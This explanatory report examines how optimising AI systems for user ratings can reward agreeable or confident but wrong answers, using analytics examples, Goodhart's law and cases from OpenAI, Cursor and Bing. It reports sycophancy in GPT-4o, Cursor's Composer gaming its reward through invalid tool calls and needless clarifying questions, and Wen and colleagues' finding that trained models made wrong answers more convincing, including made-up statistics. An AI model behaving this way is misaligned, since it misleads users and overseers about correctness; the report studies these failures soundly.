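Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons and the reward can still favour corrections, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs, but 99% prefer the correction in a tenth. In the standard model, each pair contributes the logarithm of its odds. The first nine pairs add 3.6 in favour of agreeing and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so the reward ends up favouring corrections. Obvious errors in agreeing answers can therefore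 keep a system that learns from comparisons from favouring agreement. This part of the theory does not directly cover thumbs ratings of single answers, which are a different kind of data.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question judges the answer, because that person is likely to share the misconception in the question. They did not test this. In an analytics system, the person who asks the question normally rates the answer.

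Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions with known answers. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three publicly available reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average.

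The direction of this gap predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, the answers chosen by best-of-N selection became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on prompts where corrections scored higher. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

The 30–40% is not an estimate of how often an analytics system would go wrong. The instructions to agree or to correct may also have changed the tone of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have scored an encouraging style. AI companies often use private reward models that are larger than those tested. The theorem about training assumes perfect optimisation, and the analysis of rater bias assumes unlimited comparison data. The experiments are most relevant to data questions that contain a false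 assumption, such as "why did active users fall last week?" when the number rose. They did not test guesses about an ambiguous metric, so only the mathematics applies to those. The paper also derives a penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Guessing is only one reason ratings can diverge from correctness. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together. The analytics examples below are invented.

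Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a proxy equals the goal plus unrelated error, because selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Suppose a team tries many prompts whose answers differ in correctness and in how pleasant they are to read. If both qualities follow bell curves, vary independently and affect the rating equally, on average half of the top-rated prompt's lead comes from pleasantness. With few ratings, luck inflates the lead further. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. But it is relatively mild, since the top-rated prompt can still be expected to give more correct answers than an average one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much of the lead is real.

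The severity of the effect depends on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors on a bell curve weaken the link between proxy and goal only slightly, but if very large errors are common enough, the highest proxy scores go with worse outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. An approval rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a single answer can stand out, but a reward model's scores may have no such limit. In the two-version example, even a single choice between versions does harm without any extreme errors, because replacing qualified answers with guesses raises both approval and the number of wrong answers.

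In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Software that had learned from short answers that users prefer longer ones would keep adding length even after the repetition started to annoy them. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such cases to a model that is too simple. They also describe changes of regime, where the relationship is different beyond some boundary. An analytics team may at first raise its ratings by fixing errors that users can see, which also makes the answers more correct. Once those errors are gone, the easiest way to raise ratings further may be to drop the caveats. A team that checked the link between ratings and correctness only in the first period would have found a strong one.

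Causal Goodhart occurs when a team changes a feature that correlates with good answers but doesn't cause them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. In analytics, answers that name their source table might be right more often because well-documented tables are easier to name and to query correctly. Telling the system to name a table under every answer would not improve the documentation. A team could also try to increase users' trust by putting a green "verified" badge on every figure, or change how ratings are collected by moving the thumbs-down button into a menu. Ratings might improve in each case while the queries stayed the same.

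In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals manipulates the measure. If sales staff know that ratings decide which definition of "new customer" the system uses, they can give a thumbs-up to whichever makes their results look best. Incentives can produce similar behaviour, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect after a supposed episode in colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. For example, a data team that earns a bonus for few thumbs-down clicks could ask for ratings only after easy questions. The AI model can also be the adversary if it manipulates its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this case because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

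The two-version example fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. Approval depends on both correctness and how definite the answer sounds, but the company treats it as a measure of correctness alone. If the company also responds to the test by telling the system to sound more certain, it adds a causal failure.

### When optimising ratings does make answers more correct

A more accurate system can also get a higher rating. Suppose a version C answers all 30 hard questions correctly because the data team has added the missing definitions. With 80% approval throughout, it scores 80 and beats version B's 76.5. But turning a wrong guess into a right answer adds only 0.175 approvals on average, because users would have noticed only a quarter of the errors. Turning a qualified answer into a guess adds 0.283 and takes one line in the prompt.

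With stronger optimisation, the result depends on which kinds of answer the scoring model can distinguish. The next table uses the single hard question from earlier, for which 10% of the original answers are correct guesses, 20% are wrong guesses and 70% are qualified. The scores are invented, and the shares follow from the weighting formula of Shapira and colleagues.

| How the scoring model rates answers | Wrong answers at β = 0 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
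|---|---|---|---|
| All guesses 0.683, all qualified answers 0.40 | 20% | 43% | 59% |
| Guesses with visible errors 0.10, all other guesses 0.80, qualified answers 0.40 | 20% | 44% | 57% |
| Correct guesses 0.80, wrong guesses 0.625, qualified answers 0.40 | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| All guesses 0.683; one in ten qualified answers 0.95, the rest 0.34 | 20% | 29% | 15% |

In the second row, the scoring model has learned to detect the errors that users notice. Optimisation removes almost all of those errors, but the share of wrong answers still nearly triples because the errors users miss remain. In the third row, the scoring model can also detect wrong guesses that users would miss, but it still assigns them the 62.5% approval they receive on average. Wrong answers first become more common, because correct and wrong guesses both displace qualified answers, and then less common as correct guesses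 become dominant.

The last row adapts a mathematical example from Shapira and colleagues. Qualified answers still have an average approval of 40%, but a few are excellent. Guessing increases under weak pressure, when the average matters most, but falls below its original level under strong pressure, when the few excellent answers matter most. Anyone comparing average ratings would therefore have predicted the wrong direction at β = 10.

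An incorrect rating can sometimes improve training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, simulated training with three kinds of output: one excellent but rare, one mediocre and more common, and the rest bad. With true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, training first settled on the mediocre output and stalled there. When they wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 as well, training moved straight to the excellent one. By analogy, users who mark down qualified answers might push a system towards correct figures. This would work only if the system sometimes found the correct figure and users gave wrong figures low ratings, but users don't mark down silent errors because they don't notice them.

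The mathematics behind this result covers a simplified model with a single question. In experiments with language models, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. A reward model's accuracy at ranking answers was a poor predictor of how much training with it helped, with correlations below 0.4 and sometimes below zero. A company therefore can't tell from the accuracy of its ratings alone how much it would gain by training on them.

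Older experiments on question answering show that feedback can raise accuracy when it depends on whether the answer is right. *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (Campos, Cho and colleagues, 2020) simulated users who marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. In the break-even formula, these users noticed every error. Their feedback improved the system until it performed nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), the system stored feedback on the reasoning behind its wrong answers and consulted it later. Without retraining, accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one benchmark and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. The feedback covered only the roughly 30% of training questions that the system had got wrong, so someone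 had to know which answers were wrong.

In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rated a question-answering system's answers and explained their ratings in their own words. A model trained on the ratings and explanations made the system more accurate. The system retrieved its answers from existing text, so the crowdworkers could tell from reading an answer whether it addressed the question. A manager who reads "70,000 active users" can also tell whether it addresses the question, but cannot see whether the query left out the fraud filter.

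## What happened when companies tuned products on user reactions?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Cursor have each described a time when users' reactions to a live product favoured worse behaviour. The products were OpenAI's chatbot, Microsoft's search engine and the coding assistant in Cursor's AI code editor. These cases apply only partly to analytics, mainly because users of these products could often see that something was wrong.

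### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models on several rewards at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It had found such clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data.

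User reactions also influenced which version of the update OpenAI chose to launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the process, drawing on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

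Experienced staff also chat with each new model before launch, and some of them felt that HH's behaviour was slightly off. Accounts differ on how precise their warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to three employees who spoke to the New York Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against good offline evaluations and A/B results. The company launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

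Companies have some reason to trust metrics over their staff's judgment. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, so staff are often wrong about what users will respond to. But OpenAI's testers had noticed a fault that none of the metrics covered, which is different from predicting how a metric will change.

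The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

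OpenAI does not say whether the thumbs-up rate fell during those days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to the company's "most vocal users", so the average rating may well have stayed high despite the complaints.

### How much did the thumbs data contribute?

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, and report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI's account does not compare the update with and without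 the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

The system prompt may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the original prompt, which supposedly included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". This possibility matters for analytics because data teams usually change prompts and documents rather than the model. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does, but an analytics team could still make its system more agreeable with one badly chosen sentence.

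The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Users preferred prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices, but those versions showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. The tests did not show that the model had become less capable, however, and OpenAI has not reported that the April update made more factual errors.

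The incident is therefore better evidence of how a company can choose the wrong version despite running several kinds of test, and only weak evidence that thumbs data makes figures wrong. An analytics team could make the same mistake if its verified evaluation contained only questions with one clear answer. A version that guessed what ambiguous metrics meant would pass the evaluation and win the A/B test, and only a few uneasy analysts would object.

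### What OpenAI did afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track overall progress. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or staff judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

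The rollback only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it as the default because returning to an even older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. An analytics team that rolls back a prompt could have the same problem if small changes had been making the system worse for months.

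OpenAI trained its next main model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. Once a sycophancy score becomes a training target, Goodhart's law applies to it too, so a second measurement is useful. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and it called the live ones preliminary.

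The same company also reported that GPT-5 gave 44% fewer responses with at least one major factual error than GPT-4o did. Sycophancy and errors both fell, although the two models differed in many other ways.

Infobae reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make it briefer and less flattering. But OpenAI's accompanying safety report shows higher factual error rates than for the 7 October version on all six of its measures, though lower than for the equivalent model from August. The report gives these rates only in a chart. On a set of health questions, the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The average answer to the health questions became about 12% shorter.

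OpenAI released no comparative figures for flattery, and nothing in Infobae's report shows that reducing it caused the errors. But the update shows that a company can't treat a drop in flattery as evidence of accuracy. An analytics system that stops opening with "Great question!" may still leave out the fraud filter. OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, but it evidently does not block every update that makes more errors than the last.

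OpenAI continued to use people's reactions. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a component that chooses which model answers each message and learns from users' preferences, their switches between models and measured correctness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted "better use of user signals". Whether using these signals is a mistake depends on what OpenAI weighs them against.

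Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. She accuses the company of hiding features that make ChatGPT extremely accommodating in order to keep people using it.

### Cursor: a new model every five hours

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on user reactions far more often than OpenAI updates its models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor records how people respond to the current version, converts these responses into rewards, and trains the model on them. It then runs the new version through coding tests to check for significant deterioration, and releases it if the results are good.

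Cursor moves this quickly so that the reactions come from the same version it is training, and the rewards describe what that version does. Training on reactions to an older version would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each cycle needs billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Cursor reported the following changes:

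| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how the scores on their coding tests changed. An edit that stays in the code is still better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has probably run the code since. The nearest equivalent in analytics would be a figure that stays in a slide, but people rarely check the figures in a slide, so the figure of 70,000 active users could stay there for months.

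Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer earned a better reward without doing what the developers wanted. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call. An invalid call therefore avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could earn, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

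A dashboard can have the same loophole even when no training is involved. Suppose users approve of 90% of an analytics system's answers to 80 easy questions and 40% of its answers to 20 hard ones, for an overall approval rate of 80%. A new version returns an error message on all 20 hard questions. If the dashboard leaves out failed queries, the approval rate rises to 90%, even though the system answers fewer questions and its remaining answers are no better.

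In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. In a made-up example, an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then averages −0.2, so asking a question scores higher. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the actual reward, which they don't explain further, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the model would have made far fewer edits. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

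This is the reverse of the danger in the earlier example of two analytics systems, where users approved of confident guesses more than of qualified answers. Which danger arises depends on how the metric treats an answer without a figure. Suppose a team counted only corrections of wrong figures. Version A, which gave qualified answers to the hard questions, would receive none, and version B, which guessed, would receive 5. The better version would therefore score better. But a version C that replied to all 100 questions with "which definition do you mean?" would also receive no corrections, so it would score the same as version A.

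### Bing: when worse results raised revenue

The oldest of the three cases involves user behavior rather than ratings. Around 2012, two of the main long-term goals for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, were its share of all web searches and its revenue per search. Then a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

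People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the worse search results made the ads more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers. They do not say how Microsoft discovered the bug. Microsoft had made search worse by accident, not by pursuing a bad target, but software that automatically kept whichever version scored higher on these two numbers would have kept the bug.

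To find a better metric, the researchers split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

```
queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session
```

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the company decides how many users see each version, so the number of users can't be used to tell which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's evaluation criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

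Suppose each user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. If the bug raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If frustration later reduces the sessions to 9, the total falls to 19.8, slightly below where it started. A short test that ended before the sessions dropped would show only the increase.

Revenue per user can be a reasonable metric. In a test described in the same paper, Microsoft compared six designs of a house-search box on its property site, and the winner raised revenue per user by almost 10%. The site earned most of its income from visitors clicking through to partner sites, which was also what house-hunters using the box wanted to do.

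A company could repeat Bing's mistake by reporting the number of questions its staff ask an analytics system. A manager given a figure of 70,000 might ask whether it includes fraudulent accounts, and then what the number is without them. A good first answer would have made both follow-up questions unnecessary, but because the worse system gets more questions, it looks more popular on a usage chart.

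Counting return visits would catch only some of this. In OpenAI's test, users came back more often to HH, the version that the company had to withdraw. People also return to an analytics system that misinforms them if they never find out, or if they have no other quick way to get a number.

### Do real users expose a bad change?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model trained on live reactions is at greater risk of cheating, but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempt at cheating exposes a flaw that developers can fix. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct, but both exploits they describe occurred because the reward did not capture this.

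Their examples also support the argument less than one might expect. Cursor found the needless questions through its own monitoring, and the researchers don't say how they found the broken tool calls. Both may have annoyed users, but neither behaviour stopped until Cursor changed the reward.

User reactions expose a bad change only if users notice the fault, the company records their reaction, and the metric counts that reaction against the change. Bing's users probably noticed the poor results, but the metrics counted their extra searches as success. Cursor discarded the examples that would have counted against Composer. In OpenAI's A/B test, the ratings worked as designed, and users approved of the change.

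Some faults in an analytics system would meet all three conditions. People complain when a query times out, a chart shows the wrong country or a reply gives a negative number of customers. Cursor's argument is sound for these faults, and frequent updates would let a team fix them quickly. But a silent error does not meet the first condition.

Frequent updates then become a disadvantage. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but an error in a count of active users may surface only when someone compares it with an audited report, perhaps 90 days later. A system that changed every five hours would have gone through 432 versions by then, and the team would have to work out which one introduced the mistake. Cursor expects feedback on longer coding tasks to become rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result. In analytics, later feedback would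 help only if the user had learned by then whether the figure was right.

The number of public complaints also depends on the number of users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew HH. If one in 100,000 had complained publicly that week, there would have been 5,000 complaints. At the same rate, a company with 300 users would most likely receive none, even if the fault were just as visible.

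Chat products and analytics tools are also becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced a Data plugin on 10 September that lets people ask questions about connected business data in two OpenAI products and add their team's metric definitions. A company that installs such a tool also gets whatever habits the underlying model acquired from earlier feedback, though a model that tends to flatter users won't necessarily write wrong queries.

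The lack of a published failure in analytics is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A company has little reason to publicise mistakes in an internal tool and may not know about them. Anthropic noticed its own system's accuracy falling because it was running tests with known answers. If it had looked only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it might have missed much of the decline.

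## What have experiments found when models are optimised for human approval?

The GPT-4o incident can't show what the thumbs ratings did on their own. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a reward because they choose it and measure correctness separately. But the researchers discussed here trained their models on feedback from a reward model, a simulated user or an automatic rule, rather than on live human ratings. Only one team then asked people to judge the trained models' answers, and none used questions about a company database.

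### Approval rose, but correctness barely did

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. The study used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, both now obsolete. One read a question about a long passage, chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The other solved programming problems in Python. Both tasks had an independent standard of correctness. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

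For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Because raters usually tried two or three simple tests, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this crude reward and a rater's verdict (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63).

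People then judged answers from each model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. For the reading task, the raters were 35 freelancers, and for the programs, 10 students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The freelancers had three minutes per question, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read the average passage of about 5,000 tokens. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

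| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

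The raters were no less careful with the trained models' answers. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong answers had become more convincing. The reading model made up statistics, and it contradicted itself less often than before. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem. The equivalent in analytics would be a query that returns the right total for the one month a manager remembers and wrong totals for the others.

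As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed all their tests. Correctness went up, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, had made the errors more convincing. But approval rose only slightly or fell. Training had not improved the reading model's explanations, so raters often answered "unsure". A company that trained its analytics system on the results of golden queries, then compared the versions by thumbs-up rate, might conclude that the training had achieved nothing.

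### What was wrong with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original experiment's code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning the right answers. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score only how good an argument sounded. When they reran the original experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions.

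The researchers then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy remained close to chance.

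This objection is serious but partial. Chandna and colleagues had a tight computing budget and did not repeat the human ratings, so they have not shown how convincing raters would find their repaired model's remaining errors. They also did not rerun the programming experiment with fixes. That experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check a long text for every answer. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this. They accept the general risk and note that it has appeared in products that companies optimised for user feedback.

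The rise from 42.9% to 58.5% is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. It may still be relevant to analytics, because a reward model without the story is much like a manager who sees "70,000 active users" but not the tables. The shortened stories don't resemble analytics in this way, since an analytics system can normally query the data it needs. Neither team tested the reading task in the setup most like analytics, where the system can see all the evidence but the person rewarding it can't. The programming experiment comes closer, because most of the problems were complete and the reward covered only two easy tests.

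### Why the true score peaks and then falls

Wen's team compared models before and after training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI had earlier measured what happens during optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the truth. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores.

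The score they were optimising kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the curve follows this formula:

```
gain in true score = d·(a − b·d),   where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)
```

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the system's usual ones. The constant a describes how much each step away improves the answers at first, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors eat into that improvement. The peak is at d = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gains are as follows:

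| Drafts per question | Gain in true score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

Eight drafts give 80% of the largest possible gain. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but in its formula b is multiplied by the logarithm of d instead of d. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this finding could depend on their settings.

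More data raised the true score and reduced the gap between the two scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. An in-house analytics system may struggle to collect that many. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, users rated about 7% of the answers. At that rate, 2,000 ratings would require nearly 29,000 questions, and the ratings would not be comparisons.

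The "true" score in these experiments stands for what the raters want, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not capture cases where raters choose answers that only appear to meet their needs. In analytics there are two gaps, one between the scoring model and users' ratings, and one between the ratings and correct figures. The curve describes only the first. A company that just runs the occasional A/B test or picks the best of a few drafts applies so little pressure that it would probably stay on the rising part of the curve, but that does not protect it from silent errors, which fall in the second gap. This is why the earlier two-version example did harm with a single choice and no reward model.

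### How the curve has held up

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the approach with newer models and studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters. They used its preferences to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tested these smaller models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

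The highest true score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would increase the gain by about 15%. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line fitted much worse (0.571).

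Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain from a simplified mathematical model, in which answer quality follows a bell curve:

```
gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})
```

M is the number of comparisons, K is the amount of optimisation (the square of d above), σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms determines the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit and may lead the system to exploit mistakes in the reward model. A team with few ratings should therefore optimise less.

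The pattern held when the researchers made the preferences noisy, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The noise was random and affected close comparisons most, so this result offers little reassurance about users who all make the same mistake because they don't know about a fraud filter. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as data accumulates, but collecting more ratings from these users would train the scoring model to repeat their mistake more reliably. The researchers have not tested their formula on human preferences, or on models they trained against the reward.

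*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that when a flawed score is optimised, the true score can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, instead of rising and then falling. The outcome depends on which answers the errors favour. If every user added one star to every rating, the scores would be wrong but the ranking of the answers would be unchanged, so choosing the highest-rated answer would do no harm.

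The same paper describes a case in which only the prompt changed. Wahi (2026) reported that one prompt change raised a rationale alignment score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, but the system identified defects no more precisely. The score did not measure human approval, but a similar prompt edit in analytics could produce an explanation that uses all the right terms under a figure whose query is still wrong.

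### Does training for agreement make a model overconfident?

A good analytics system should be less certain when the data or the definition is doubtful. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) examined whether sycophancy training damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 answers an 80% probability of being correct, about 80 should be correct.

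One researcher trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Words that express certainty earned up to 0.5 more. He then tested this model, the original model and a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Version | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Correct answers |
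|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.7 points | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 9.9 points | 53.9% |
| Trained for sycophancy | 10.3 points | 54.9% |

The 0.6-point difference between the sycophantic and untrained versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. Sahoo suggests that the training was too short and that the model was resistant to it, since it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training.

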